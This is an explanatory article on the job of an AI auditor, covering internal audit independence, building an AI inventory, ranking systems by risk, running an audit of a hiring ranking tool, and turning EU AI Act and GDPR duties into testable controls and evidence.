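# The Job of an AI Auditor: Checking AI Systems for Compliance, Safeguards and Risk Inside Organisations

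## What an AI auditor is and where the job sits in an organisation

An AI auditor checks an organisation's AI systems, and the rules and safeguards around them, against stated criteria and reports the results to people who can act on them. The systems may rank job applicants, score loan applications or answer customers' questions. Some AI auditors work for the organisation they audit, while others work for audit firms, certification bodies or public authorities. The occupation is new, and many people who do this work have a different job title.

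An AI auditor conducts AI audits. Each audit systematically examines an AI system, or how an organisation governs it, against stated criteria and ends in a reported conclusion. For example, an employer with 8,000 staff and 40 AI systems might buy a tool that ranks job applications, with a policy that a recruiter must review every rejection before the applicant hears of it. An audit would examine the tool, the recruiters and the policy.

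Several kinds of work resemble such an audit. Model evaluation measures what a model does, for instance how often the tool's top-ranked applicants match the choices of experienced recruiters. An auditor may use or repeat that measurement, but also has to know what score would be good enough and who decided that. The people who run the tool monitor it continuously, with alerts when scores shift or the service fails. Compliance work involves writing the policy, training the recruiters and filing the documents so that the organisation meets its obligations. The auditor checks at intervals whether all this happened and whether it was enough.

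Accountants use similar terms to mean using AI as a tool when auditing a company's accounts. *AI related risks in audit* (2026), from ACCA, a professional body for accountants, describes guidance that the UK's audit regulator issued in March 2026 on generative and agentic AI in audit engagements. The risks in this case are to the quality of the accounts audit, and the accountants remain accountable for it.

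### Criteria, evidence, controls and findings

The basic vocabulary comes from the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the international association of people who audit the organisations they work for. The IIA's *Glossary Comparison* (2024) defines criteria as "specifications of the desired state of the activity under review". For the employer above, one criterion is the sentence in its policy saying that a recruiter reviews every rejection. A criterion has to be specific enough for an auditor to tell whether the organisation has failed to meet it. A promise to "use AI responsibly" can't be audited until someone has spelled out what it commits the organisation to.

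A control is an action that people take to keep a risk within bounds. In this case, it is the ten-minute review in which a recruiter opens the application and decides whether the tool ranked it fairly. The policy is easy to confuse with the review because both concern the same act, but the policy is a written text, and the review it describes may not take place.

Evidence is anything that shows the auditor what is actually happening, such as the system's log of which recruiter opened which application and when. If the auditor draws 200 rejections from that log and finds no recruiter's name against 14 of them, that is a finding, which the IIA defines as a gap between the criteria and the condition of the activity under review.

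The auditor must judge the findings together to conclude whether performance was satisfactory. Fourteen missing reviews in one week, when the log was down, mean something different from fourteen spread over a year. The reported conclusion provides assurance, meaning that it is backed by evidence and people outside the audited team can rely on it. The IIA distinguishes limited from reasonable assurance according to the nature, timing and extent of the auditor's procedures. Auditors call the risk left after management's safeguards residual risk, and some remains even when every control works. For example, a recruiter can open each application, spend ten minutes on it and still defer to the ranking.

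### Where the job comes from

AI auditing draws on two traditions. The older one is the audit of accounts, from which companies developed internal audit as a wider check on how they run themselves. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) dates from 1941 and, according to its *Tone at the Top* (2026), has more than 265,000 members. When companies moved their ledgers onto computers, auditors had to ask who could change a program and who could open the data. IT audit grew out of those questions, which AI auditors still ask. Auditors in this tradition have a mandate and expect the organisation to cooperate by handing over its records.

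The second tradition does not assume this. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) recounts how researchers tested for discrimination by sending pairs of people who were similar except in one respect, such as ethnicity, to the same landlord. Over many visits, they looked for a pattern in who was treated worse. In 2014 Sandvig and colleagues proposed the same approach for algorithms, with designs that ranged from reading the code to having real or simulated users interact with a system and recording how it responded. For the ranking tool, this would mean submitting matched applications that differ only in the applicant's name. An outsider can do this without the employer's consent, but could not learn whether a recruiter had looked at anything.

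In 2020 Raji and colleagues published a framework for internal algorithm audits, which are carried out within the organisation that builds the system. The framework came three years before ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, and also predates the EU's AI Act, so an auditor in 2026 has criteria to work from that did not exist then. Kun cites the framework for the observation that audits in government, banking and healthcare follow very clear guidelines. Toolmakers have since tried to supply similar guidelines for AI.

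In 2024, Ojewale and colleagues, whose work Kun summarises, interviewed experts and reviewed 435 AI audit tools, which they sorted by the stage of an audit each one supports. The seven stages are discovering possible harms, choosing the norms to apply, gathering information with the developer's help, gathering it from outside, analysing performance, communicating the results, and pressing for change. The last stage, which they call audit advocacy, reflects the list's academic origins; an internal auditor also seeks change, but through a report to the board.

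### The three lines model

The three lines model sets out how that report reaches the board and why the board should believe it. The model divides duties between those who run a system, those who set and monitor the rules on risk, and internal audit, which checks both. Financial firms worked this way before it became a general scheme. A 2003 paper by the UK's financial regulator noted that many firms had adopted "three lines of defence", according to Protecht's *The Three Lines in 2026* (2026). The IIA popularised an international version in 2013 and dropped the word "defence" in 2020, reasoning that organisations also have to take risks to succeed.

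The IIA published the current version of its statement on the Three Lines Model on 8 July 2026. Mims (2026) reports in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* that it keeps the core structure and expands on accountability, independence and coordination. The IIA's earlier paper is therefore still a guide to who does what.

At the employer, the first line is the recruiters and the team that runs the ranking tool. They own the risk that the tool treats applicants unfairly, and they operate the controls. The second line is the risk and compliance specialists, who help write the rules and who monitor and challenge the first line's work. The AI auditor belongs to the third line. All three lines work at the same time.

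Independence from management distinguishes the third line, and the IIA ties it to three conditions: accountability to the board, free access to the people, resources and data the work requires, and freedom from interference in planning and carrying it out. To protect this independence, the board hires and fires the head of internal audit, whom the IIA calls the chief audit executive. The board also approves and funds the audit plan, and meets the chief audit executive without managers present. The chief audit executive may still answer to a senior manager on administrative matters.

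A risk or compliance department can also report directly to the board, and in banking the law sometimes requires it. But the IIA holds that second-line roles are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting lines, because their advice and challenge form part of management's decisions. For example, an AI compliance officer who helped choose the ranking tool has a stake in its success.

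Problems arise when auditors take on second-line work, which is tempting for a company that is new to AI and whose auditors already know how controls operate. If the chief audit executive also runs the committee that approves AI tools, the audit team cannot give the board independent assurance about those approvals. The IIA's 2026 statement accepts that chief audit executives sometimes take on second-line duties and calls for safeguards when they do. Protecht objects that safeguards do not resolve every concern about auditors reviewing their own work, and that the new papers could be used to expand internal audit's role. Protecht sells software to risk departments, so it has an interest in where that role ends. Its objection about self-review is still valid, and it applies more strongly when an auditor helps to design a control.

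### Internal, external, certification and public auditors

Most of what a reader can infer from an audit depends on who commissioned it. Four kinds of auditor might examine the same ranking tool.

| Auditor | Reports to | Access | Who reads the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditor | The organisation's board | People, records and data across the organisation, on the board's authority | The board, senior managers and the audited team |
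| Hired external auditor | The client, or whoever the law names where a law requires the audit | Whatever the contract or the law provides | The client, and sometimes regulators, customers or the public |
| Certification auditor | The certification body | The policies, processes and records that the certificate will cover | The audited organisation sees the report; its customers see the certificate |
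| Regulator's inspector | A public authority | Whatever the statute allows the authority to demand | The authority, and a court or the public if the case goes further |

According to the IIA, organisations bring in external auditors either to satisfy laws and regulators or because management or the board wants assurance beyond its internal sources. In the second case, the client usually decides what the auditor may see and whether anyone else reads the report. An outsider who does not know the scope of such an audit therefore learns little from a favourable result.

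Certification auditors have less of that freedom because they work to a fixed standard. For AI this is usually ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which covers the policies, objectives and processes by which an organisation develops, provides or uses AI responsibly. ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* describes a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006:2025, intended to make audits of these management systems more consistent. ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026) gives general guidance on running an audit programme and judging whether auditors are competent. These audits assess the management system, so a certificate shows customers that the employer has an orderly way of governing its 40 AI systems, but does not establish whether the ranking tool treats men and women alike.

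These audits overlap, and the IIA's standards require the chief audit executive to coordinate with other providers of assurance and consider relying on their work. If an outside firm has already tested the ranking tool for bias, the internal auditor can check that firm's method and spend the time saved auditing the recruiters. The IIA reports a 2026 survey of nearly 2,000 risk, audit and compliance professionals by the publisher Wolters Kluwer, in which 60% of organisations had not begun to integrate their assurance work or were in the early stages, and only 9% had a mature arrangement.

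Auditors also differ in what they can do when the audited party ignores them. Kun defines accountability as a relation in which a forum can demand information from an actor, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. He holds that there is no accountability without the sanction. An audit supplies the information. A public authority can usually add a penalty, and a certification body can withhold its certificate. Internal auditors and hired external auditors cannot impose sanctions themselves, so they depend on a board, a client or a regulator to act on their findings.

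### The auditor in the European role profiles

The most detailed public description of the job is in CWA 18398, *AI Professional Role Profiles and Educational Profiles*, which the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) published on 24 June 2026. It describes 37 roles in seven families, from data scientist to chief AI officer. The participants in one workshop drafted and approved this workshop agreement, and CEN states that it can in no way count as an official standard. CEN-CENELEC's *A new CEN Workshop Agreement to support AI skills and professionalism* presents the agreement as a common reference for employers and educators.

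The openly available text is the February 2026 draft, on which CEN-CENELEC's *Draft CWA for comment* (2026) invited comments until 5 April. What follows comes from that draft, and the final wording may differ. The published version still includes the auditor's profile, as shown by SFIA's *Illustrative levelled role archetypes for CWA 18398 AI Professional Role Profiles*. SFIA, the body behind a widely used digital skills framework, summarises the profile's focus there as independent audits of AI systems, controls, evidence and compliance.

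CEN's draft gives the AI auditor (profile 5.4) a two-part mission. The auditor independently reviews whether processes and controls are effective and whether the organisation complies with its legal obligations and policies. The auditor also evaluates, tests and verifies the AI itself, including algorithms, models and data streams. It is hard to find someone who can both interview a head of recruitment about approvals and test a model for bias. CEN allows for this in its list of tasks by mentioning technical resources that the auditor can call on.

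An AI auditor produces an audit plan and scope, audit reports, findings and an assessment of compliance with the AI Act. The auditor also audits models and processes, reviews documentation, and tests for fairness, bias and accuracy. In addition, the auditor contributes to documents that other people own, such as the governance framework and the risk assessment register.

CEN names seventeen main tasks, in no particular order. Arranged as an auditor would meet them at the employer, they look roughly like this:

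- Fix the scope: the ranking tool alone, or the whole hiring process with the recruiters in it.
- Collect evidence by holding meetings, conducting interviews, and reading project documents and decision logs, and judge whether it is sufficient.
- Assess whether the governance policies are effective, and verify that the employer has put its risk controls into practice.
- Test the system for bias, accuracy and robustness, and evaluate its performance and transparency.
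- Document the findings, recommend remedies to management, and report to governance committees or regulators.
- Return later for a follow-up audit to see whether the corrections happened.

The remaining tasks mostly concern the auditor's own conduct and continued learning, and CEN also sets a level for each competence. One task, to "provide a certificate decision", fits badly with the rest because it is the work of a certification body. It includes the power to block a first certificate. An internal auditor who certified her own employer would not convince outsiders, so the profile is best read as a composite of several jobs.

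The CEN draft also has an odd measure of the auditor's success, which is "achievement of company quality goals regarding the AI system". An employer that took this literally would reward its auditor when the ranking tool met its targets, giving her a reason to find that it had. That incentive would conflict with the IIA's conditions for independence. It would be safer to measure whether the audits covered the systems that matter and whether later events confirmed the findings.

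### Neighbouring roles and other titles

CEN puts three other profiles in the governance family with the auditor. The AI governance officer sets up the AI policies, the approval process through which the employer bought the ranking tool, and the committees that decide such matters. The AI risk manager identifies what could go wrong with the tool, estimates how likely and how serious each problem is, plans the response and keeps a risk register for all AI projects. The AI compliance officer keeps track of the law, documents how the organisation's risk classification applies to the tool, trains staff and deals with supervisory authorities. All three produce work that the auditor later examines. SFIA's mapping puts the specialist who evaluates models in the development family, and the one who monitors them in operations, rather than in governance.

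The AI auditor's job is hardest to separate from compliance, because the compliance officer also audits. CEN lists regular audits of AI systems among the compliance officer's tasks, with reports to senior management and regulatory bodies. In the three lines model these are second-line reviews, because the compliance officer develops and enforces the AI policy and then checks whether people follow it. Such a review may well be thorough, and it can catch the missing recruiter reviews months before internal audit arrives. But the board cannot learn from it whether the compliance officer's own policy was any good. A company that says it regularly audits its AI may mean either this kind of review or an internal audit, so it is worth asking which.

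An AI auditor can be hard to identify by job title. CEN distinguishes a role from a job, because one person's job can contain several roles and the title may not mention AI. For the auditor's role alone, it lists eleven related titles, including algorithm auditor, AI assurance lead, model audit specialist, and technology and AI audit lead. At an employer of 8,000 people, the work could easily fall to an IT auditor who spends part of the year on AI.

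Large organisations can split the roles between specialists. In small ones, a single person may develop an AI system, run it and oversee it, which CEN describes as a normal effect of limited staff. By the IIA's standards, this leaves the organisation without a third line, since nobody can give independent assurance about their own work. The IIA allows an organisation to contract out all or part of its internal audit, so a small company can hire a contractor to fill the auditor's role for a few weeks a year, as long as the contractor answers to the board and did not help build or run the system.

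## Choosing which systems to audit and planning the work

An auditor who can finish four AI audits a year would need ten years to audit an employer's 40 systems. Few auditors can expect more help. The Internal Audit Foundation's *2026 North American Pulse of Internal Audit* (2026) surveyed 373 heads of internal audit, and 30% called their funding insufficient in 2025, up from 22% the year before. The auditor therefore has to choose which systems to audit, and she can consider only those she knows about.

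### Building the AI inventory

The IIA (2024) describes how to find the AI systems an organisation uses in its *Artificial Intelligence Auditing Framework*, first issued in 2017 and later updated to cover tools such as ChatGPT. The framework follows the three lines model. It covers what the board should oversee, how managers should run AI and control its risks, and what internal auditors should examine, and it ends with a checklist. The IIA recommends starting by asking how the organisation uses AI. The auditor asks the data science team or, where nobody is sure, the IT department. Many organisations don't manage AI centrally, so the auditor usually has to ask other departments too.

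She then works with managers to draw up an AI inventory, a list of the systems in use or planned. Under the IIA's guidance, each entry records the system's purpose, the specific tool, who uses, manages and oversees it, and its risks. For the ranking tool, the entry might name 60 recruiters as users, the recruitment systems team as manager, the head of HR as overseer and unfair rejection as the main risk.

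Suppose the auditor finds 22 of the employer's systems through purchase records. She goes through invoices and software subscriptions and asks each buyer what the product does, which is how she finds the ranking tool. She won't find free tools this way, and she could easily miss a subscription that someone charged to a company card.

Sign-in records and network logs add six more systems, including a translation website into which staff paste contracts. This works only if the IT department keeps such logs. Optro, a company that sells audit and risk software, reports in *Benchmarking AI governance* that 28% of organisations log AI use.

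Interviews add eight more systems. Weaver's *AI Is Here*, a guide from an audit firm, recommends asking department heads how they make decisions and where automation plays a role. This is more useful than asking whether they use AI, because a warehouse manager may not think of the program that plans safety inspections as AI.

The last four come from vendor contracts and product notices, where the auditor looks for AI features in software the employer bought for another purpose. She also checks whether each contract includes a right to audit the vendor, as the IIA recommends. Without that right, she may have to rely on the vendor's account of how the tool works.

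The total of 40 includes only what she found. A recruiter who pastes CVs into a chatbot on his own phone leaves no invoice or log entry, and has good reason not to mention it in an interview. Optro surveyed 822 experts for *The AI oversight gap*. Its *AI governance stats for 2026* (2026) reports that, in that survey, 35% of organisations described unapproved use, or "shadow AI", as pervasive or widespread, and only 25% had comprehensive visibility of how their employees use AI.

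AI features added to existing software are also easy to miss, because they may arrive without a purchase, a new contract or an unfamiliar web address in the logs. For example, a supplier might add automatic summaries to the payroll system in a routine update. According to Security MEA's *56% of Organisations Use Embedded AI, Creating Governance Gaps*, which covers the same survey, 56% of organisations use AI embedded in vendors' tools, and 44% of respondents worried that staff were unaware of it.

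The IIA proposes requiring formal approval for each new use of AI, which also keeps the list current, and adding a question about AI to the vendor management policy. The employer could ask every software supplier that question once a year. Neither step will catch the recruiter with the phone, so the auditor should tell the board that the list is incomplete and where the gaps probably are.

### Ranking the systems

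The IIA begins with inherent risk, which combines impact and likelihood before controls are taken into account. The auditor then considers how far the controls reduce that risk. The IIA offers no formula and holds that no single method suits every organisation. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, looks at how many people a failure could affect, how sensitive the data is, and how much damage or distress is likely. It also considers complaints, reported breaches, press coverage and whistleblower tips.

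The auditor might score each of the employer's AI systems from 1 to 5 on five criteria: possible harm to an individual, number of people affected, autonomy (how much the system does before a human steps in), legal exposure and weakness of the existing controls. Autonomy matters more now than when the IIA updated its framework, whose examples of generative AI are mainly chatbots and tools that produce images, music or code. AI agents carry out multi-step tasks on their own, and Optro cites Deloitte figures showing that close to three quarters of companies plan to deploy them within two years. Only 21% report a mature model for governing them.

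The 40 systems include a ranking tool that handles 30,000 applications a year and a chatbot that answers 400,000 customer enquiries a year. Nobody checks the chatbot's answers before customers see them. Another system, the inspection planner, proposes how often mechanics check the lifting equipment in a warehouse where 150 people work, and a supervisor approves its schedule.

| System | Harm | People | Autonomy | Legal exposure | Weak controls | Equal weights | More weight on harm and law |
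|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking tool | 4 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.6 | 3.9 |
| Customer chatbot | 2 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Inspection planner | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2.6 | 3.1 |

With equal weights, the total is the average of the five scores, and the chatbot comes first. In the last column, harm and legal exposure count for 30% each, weak controls for 20%, and people and autonomy for 10% each. The ranking tool now leads by 0.6, although the systems have not changed. The weights reflect a judgement about what matters most to the employer, so the auditor should agree them with the board before anyone sees the totals. The IIA's *AI Framework Support Tools* include a questionnaire that helps audit committees assess whether the audit plan covers AI adequately.

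The totals are less precise than they look. With equal weights, the chatbot's total is 0.2 higher than the ranking tool's, the same amount that one point on one criterion adds. Two sensible auditors could easily differ by one point on how harmful a wrong chatbot answer is.

Averaging also hides severe harm to a small number of people. The inspection planner comes last under both sets of weights, even though a missed fault could kill someone. One solution is a rule outside the scoring, for example that any system that scores 5 for harm gets an audit at least every two years.

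A more serious problem is that some scores rest on assumptions that the audit is supposed to test. The ranking tool gets a 2 for autonomy on the assumption that a recruiter reviews every rejection. If the recruiters approve rejections without opening them, the true score is 5 and the total rises to 4.2 under either set of weights. The auditor can't know which score is right until she has done the audit. It therefore makes sense to use the totals to sort the 40 systems into rough groups, and to choose within the top group through a discussion that considers recent complaints.

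### One audit from opening to closing meeting

The auditor chooses the ranking tool and plans an eight-week audit. Vault, a careers publisher, says AI audits last from a few days to a few months. The ICO's guide to its own AI audits describes the stages in unusual detail for a public document, and an internal auditor can follow much the same order.

**Scope and criteria (week 1).** The ICO holds an introductory call to settle the scope and a separate opening meeting on the first day of fieldwork. An internal auditor who already knows the department can combine them. Under the agenda in the ICO's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Audit* template, the organisation presents its system, and both sides confirm the scope and controls and agree dates for the evidence, interviews and report. At the employer, the head of recruitment demonstrates the tool and agrees with the auditor to cover all rejections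 in the past 12 months, the recruiters' reviews and the vendor's contract, but not interviews or job offers. The criteria are the employer's policy, the contract and the laws that apply to hiring. A few days later, the auditor confirms the scope and criteria in a letter of engagement to avoid disputes about the scope once the findings are in.

The auditor spends most of weeks 2 and 3 reading documents and chasing missing files. The ICO's requests include policies, technical specifications, privacy notices, training modules and risk registers. For the ranking tool, the auditor adds the vendor's test results and applicants' complaints. If the vendor won't describe the data it used to train the tool, the IIA advises recording the gap and reporting it as a possible risk.

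The auditor uses the documents to judge design effectiveness, which is whether a control would contain the risk if it worked as described. She draws up a matrix that lists each risk beside the control meant to contain it. *Auditing AI*, a set of training slides (McDowell, 2025), pairs the risk of lacking comprehensive AI policies with a control that includes regularly updating them. An auditor couldn't test that without knowing how often "regularly" means. She can spot such vagueness early by adding a third column for the evidence she will ask for.

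| Risk | Control | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|
| The tool ranks a suitable applicant too low | A recruiter reviews the application before the rejection goes out | Log of who opened each application, and when |
| The tool disadvantages one sex or ethnic group | HR compares outcomes by group every quarter | The last four comparisons and any action that followed |
| The vendor changes the model unnoticed | The contract requires 30 days' notice, and IT retests the tool | Notices received and retest records |
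| Recruiters do not know how to overrule a ranking | Recruiters complete training before they get an account | Training records set against the list of account holders |

In week 4, the auditor begins fieldwork and examines operating effectiveness, which is whether the controls worked over the period. She interviews recruiters, watches some of them process applications on a shared screen, and draws a sample of rejections from the log. Working papers that the ICO (2023) released in response to a freedom of information request divide 13 topics among four sessions, the last of which covers trade-offs, statistical accuracy, discrimination and bias, and human review. An auditor has to ask different people about these, because a recruiter can explain how she reviews a rejection but probably not how the vendor measured accuracy. The IIA does not expect internal auditors to know every technical detail,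 and suggests bringing in outside specialists for work such as deciphering algorithms.

At the end of each day, ICO auditors raise any concerns with their contact at the organisation, who can look for further evidence while the auditors are still there. If 14 rejections in the auditor's sample lack a recruiter's name, for example, the recruitment team may be able to show by the next morning that the log was down. At the closing meeting on Friday, the auditor goes through the major concerns with the senior managers, who should have heard most of them during the week.

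The auditor writes the report in weeks 5 to 8. The ICO's fieldwork takes three to five days, and the ICO normally issues a draft report 10 to 15 working days after that. An AI auditor can therefore expect to spend more time checking notes against evidence and writing than interviewing. The ICO's draft contains a rating for each area in scope, the failures to meet requirements and a prioritised list of recommendations. The organisation accepts, partly accepts or rejects each recommendation and states who will do what by when.

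The ICO cautions that an inspection of three to five days can't be conclusive. The IIA expects internal auditors will probably be able to give only limited assurance on AI, because the technology is complex and changes quickly. For the ranking tool, an eight-week audit should be long enough to show whether recruiters reviewed the sampled rejections, but it may not show why the tool ranks applicants as it does.

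Internal audit teams also use part of the year to give advice. Heads of internal audit in the Foundation's survey reported that about three quarters of their teams' work was assurance and a quarter was advice. For AI, the advice might include helping managers start the inventory or commenting on a draft policy.

### One-off, annual, pre-launch and continuous audits

The eight-week audit could be a one-off prompted by a complaint. A one-off audit suits a narrow question, such as whether the tool treated one group of applicants unfairly last spring, but the answer may no longer hold after the vendor updates the model. Danephraim Abule Endashaw, an audit director at Awash Bank in Ethiopia, argues in an article for ISACA, an association of IT auditors, that AI needs assurance at every stage of its life. He considers monitoring and maintenance the most critical stage because a model's performance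 can decline as it processes new data.

An annual audit lets the auditor test a full year of recruiters' reviews and check whether last year's corrections lasted. But auditing four systems every year would take all her auditing time and leave the other 36 unaudited. Auditing the ranking tool every year and most of the others less often would be easier to sustain.

Before launch, the employer can still change the design cheaply or decline to buy the tool. Klokner (2026) reports in *AI in the Audit Room* that internal auditors often discover AI errors only after directors, regulators or the public have seen the results. A review before launch might catch some of these errors, but recruiters will not yet have reviewed any real rejections, so the auditor can assess only whether the control would work as designed. To stay independent, she should leave the launch decision to management.

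Continuous auditing means running an automated check at short intervals, such as a nightly search of the log for rejections without a recruiter's name. The auditor would learn of a missing review the next day instead of waiting up to a year. But the check can't detect a recruiter who opens each application without reading it. The recruitment team also needs its own alerts, because if it relies on the auditor's, she has in effect taken over a first-line control. For the ranking tool, the best plan is probably a pre-launch review of each major new version, the nightly check, and a full audit every year or two.

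### How many organisations do this

Optro's survey of 822 experts found that 50% of organisations had policies on AI use and data, 34% had a formal model inventory and 21% tested for bias and fairness. Audits appear to be more common than inventories. *AI Use Has Reached 90% in Internal Audit. Is Assurance Keeping Up?* (Loupe, 2026) reports that 77% of internal audit functions include AI assessments in their audit plans. If both figures held for the same organisations, at least 43% would be planning to audit AI without a formal list of it. However, the figures may describe different kinds of organisation, and some of the planned audits may not have been completed.

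Surveys give conflicting impressions of whether organisations could pass an AI audit. In Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report*, 78% of 950 senior business leaders lacked strong confidence that they could pass an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. CPA Practice Advisor's *74% of Enterprises Say They Are Audit-Ready for AI* covers a survey in which nearly three quarters of respondents said they could pass an AI compliance audit today. The wording may explain part of the difference, since people can expect to pass without being strongly confident. Only 27% of respondents in the second survey reported fully mature governance programmes, which makes its optimistic result harder to believe.

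AuditBoard, an audit software company, surveyed 213 internal audit leaders and found that 63% of organisations lack an AI risk framework, SecurityInformed reports. An auditor in such an organisation has few internal rules to audit against, so she will have to take most of her criteria from laws and outside standards.

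## Turning laws and standards into things to check

Laws seldom specify what an auditor should check. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act, for instance, will require an employer that uses an AI hiring tool to assign oversight of it to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority". The auditor has to work out what those words require of this employer, which control should meet the requirement, how to test that control and what evidence the test needs.

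### From legal text to evidence

For the ranking tool, authority could mean that any of the 60 recruiters can overrule a low ranking without asking a manager. The employer either meets that requirement or doesn't. The control is an override button in the recruiters' accounts and a sentence in the policy allowing them to use it. To test the control, the auditor asks a recruiter to demonstrate an override, then searches the past year's log for real ones. Her evidence is the account permissions, the policy and the log entries. If the log contains no overrides, the recruiters may believe that nobody wants them to use the button, even if it works.

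Article 26 also requires the employer to give these people the support they need, which surely includes time. The auditor can calculate whether they have enough of it before she interviews anyone. Suppose the recruiters reject 27,000 of the year's 30,000 applicants and each review takes ten minutes. The reviews then take 4,500 hours a year, or 75 hours for each recruiter, which is manageable. But if half the rejections fall in the two weeks after graduate recruitment closes, each recruiter needs 37.5 hours for reviews in that fortnight, on top of other work, and the control is most likely to fail then.

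An auditor who misreads the law will collect the wrong evidence. If she takes "competence" to mean "has completed the course", she will gather 60 completion certificates and find nothing wrong, even if the course is a 12-minute video. She isn't the employer's lawyer, so before testing she should ask the legal department to confirm the list of requirements in writing. Otherwise the head of recruitment can reject a finding by reading the law differently.

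### Which systems the AI Act treats as high-risk

Most of the AI Act's detailed duties apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *AI Act Update* (2026), by the law firm Skadden, describes two kinds of high-risk system. The first is AI that serves as a safety component of a product, such as a lift, that already needs an outside safety assessment. The second is AI intended for a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, such as employment decisions or credit scoring. A listed system can be exempt if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

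The vendor might claim that exception by calling the ranking tool decision support, since a recruiter makes the final choice. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, make this argument hard to defend. Angene's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (2026) explains that a tool can be high-risk if it materially influences an employment decision, even if a human makes the final decision. McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists tools that score, rank or shortlist candidates among the draft's high-risk examples. The law firm Cuatrecasas adds that a system that profiles people, as data protection law defines profiling, can never use the exception.

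A system's legal risk class does not always match the harm it could do. The auditor ranked the employer's inspection planner highest for possible harm, but it is probably not high-risk in law. It is scheduling software that is not part of the lifting equipment, and its purpose is not on the law's high-risk list. The auditor should still keep it in her plan and test it against workplace safety law and the employer's own rules.

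She also needs to know whether the employer is a provider or a deployer, because the Act gives them different duties. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market, while a deployer uses it at work. The vendor is the provider of the ranking tool, and the employer is its deployer. But under Article 25 a deployer can become a provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifying it, or changing another system's purpose to a high-risk one. If the recruiters instructed a general office chatbot to rank applicants, the employer could take on all the duties of a provider without having written any software. The chatbot's supplier might give little help, since it need not hand over documentation if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. The chatbot's terms of use are therefore worth reading.

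### What applies now and what comes later

The high-risk duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them to 2 December 2027. For AI built into regulated products, the date moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, the dates moved because the technical standards were late and countries were late in setting up the national authorities that would enforce the rules.

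A rule on older systems could matter more to the employer than the delay. If the vendor placed the ranking tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk duties will apply to the vendor and the employer only if the tool's design changes significantly on or after that date. The rule uses the date when the first unit of that type and model went on the market, so the exemption also covers a customer who buys an identical copy in 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The auditor should record the tool's first release date and keep every change notice the vendor sends. The exemption may not last long for software that vendors update several times a year, and people will probably dispute which changes count as significant.

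Several parts of the Act already apply. Its prohibitions took effect in February 2025 and include most uses of AI to infer people's emotions at work, so a video interview tool that rates enthusiasm should be checked immediately. A prohibition on AI that makes intimate images of people without their consent followed on 2 December 2026. According to the law firm Steptoe, the July regulation did not suspend the duties on general-purpose models, which fall on the companies that develop them, and most transparency duties started on schedule on 2 August 2026. These cover the employer's customer chatbot, because people must be able to tell that they are talking to a machine.

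Training is also already a duty, though a weaker one since July. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a given level. An auditor can therefore report that the employer has done nothing for its warehouse supervisors, but can no longer treat one supervisor's failed quiz as a breach.

Other EU law covers the ranking tool in the meantime. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that seriously affect a person and are based solely on automated processing. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a score can count as such a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. If recruiters approve rejections without reviewing them, the employer may already be breaking the law. Until December 2027, the auditor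 can report a gap against Article 26 as a lack of readiness, but a gap against the GDPR or discrimination law as a possible breach.

### Oversight, logs and notices for the ranking tool

The AI Act splits human oversight between the vendor and the employer. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to choose and equip those people, follow the vendor's instructions and monitor how the tool performs. An auditor at the employer checks whether the employer meets its duties. She reads the vendor's instructions mainly to learn what the employer has to follow and whether anything is missing.

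| Duty of the employer | Requirement | Control | Test | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assign competent people to oversee the tool | Every reviewer has training and can overrule a ranking | IT opens an account only after training | Match account holders to training records; watch an override | Account list, course content, override log |
| Monitor the tool and suspend it if it presents a risk | Somebody has the power to switch it off | A named manager acts on set triggers | Rehearse a suspension | Trigger list, rehearsal notes, past alerts |
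| Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | No log disappears early | An automatic retention setting | Retrieve a log entry from six months ago | The retrieved entry and the setting |
| Tell applicants that a high-risk system is in use | Every applicant receives a notice | Text on the application form | Submit a test application in each language | Dated screenshots |
| Inform affected workers and their representatives | Staff who apply for internal jobs know beforehand | HR sends a notice before launch | Compare the notice date with the launch date | The notice and its recipients |

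Companies often lack evidence for the first two rows. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. It says an auditor needs to see the named reviewer, what that person may decide, what triggers an intervention, where a problem goes next, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. For the ranking tool, a trigger might be a sudden fall in the share of women among top-ranked applicants. Without a trigger, a manager who can suspend the tool has no agreed point at which to do so.

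The Act's minimum logging requirements may not give the auditor what she needs. The European Commission's *Article 12* text requires the vendor to build a system that can record events automatically over its lifetime. The rest of the article, given in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, requires those records to help people identify risky situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 26 requires the employer to keep the logs for at least six months, so an auditor reviewing 12 months of rejections could find half the logs gone without any breach of that article.

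Article 26 may also not cover the most useful record. The ranking tool's log might contain each applicant's score and the version of the model that produced it. But if recruiters open applications in a separate HR program, only that program's log can show who reviewed what. The employer could then keep every log that Article 26 covers and still be unable to prove that recruiters reviewed any applications. The auditor should raise this early in the year, because nobody can recreate a deleted log during fieldwork.

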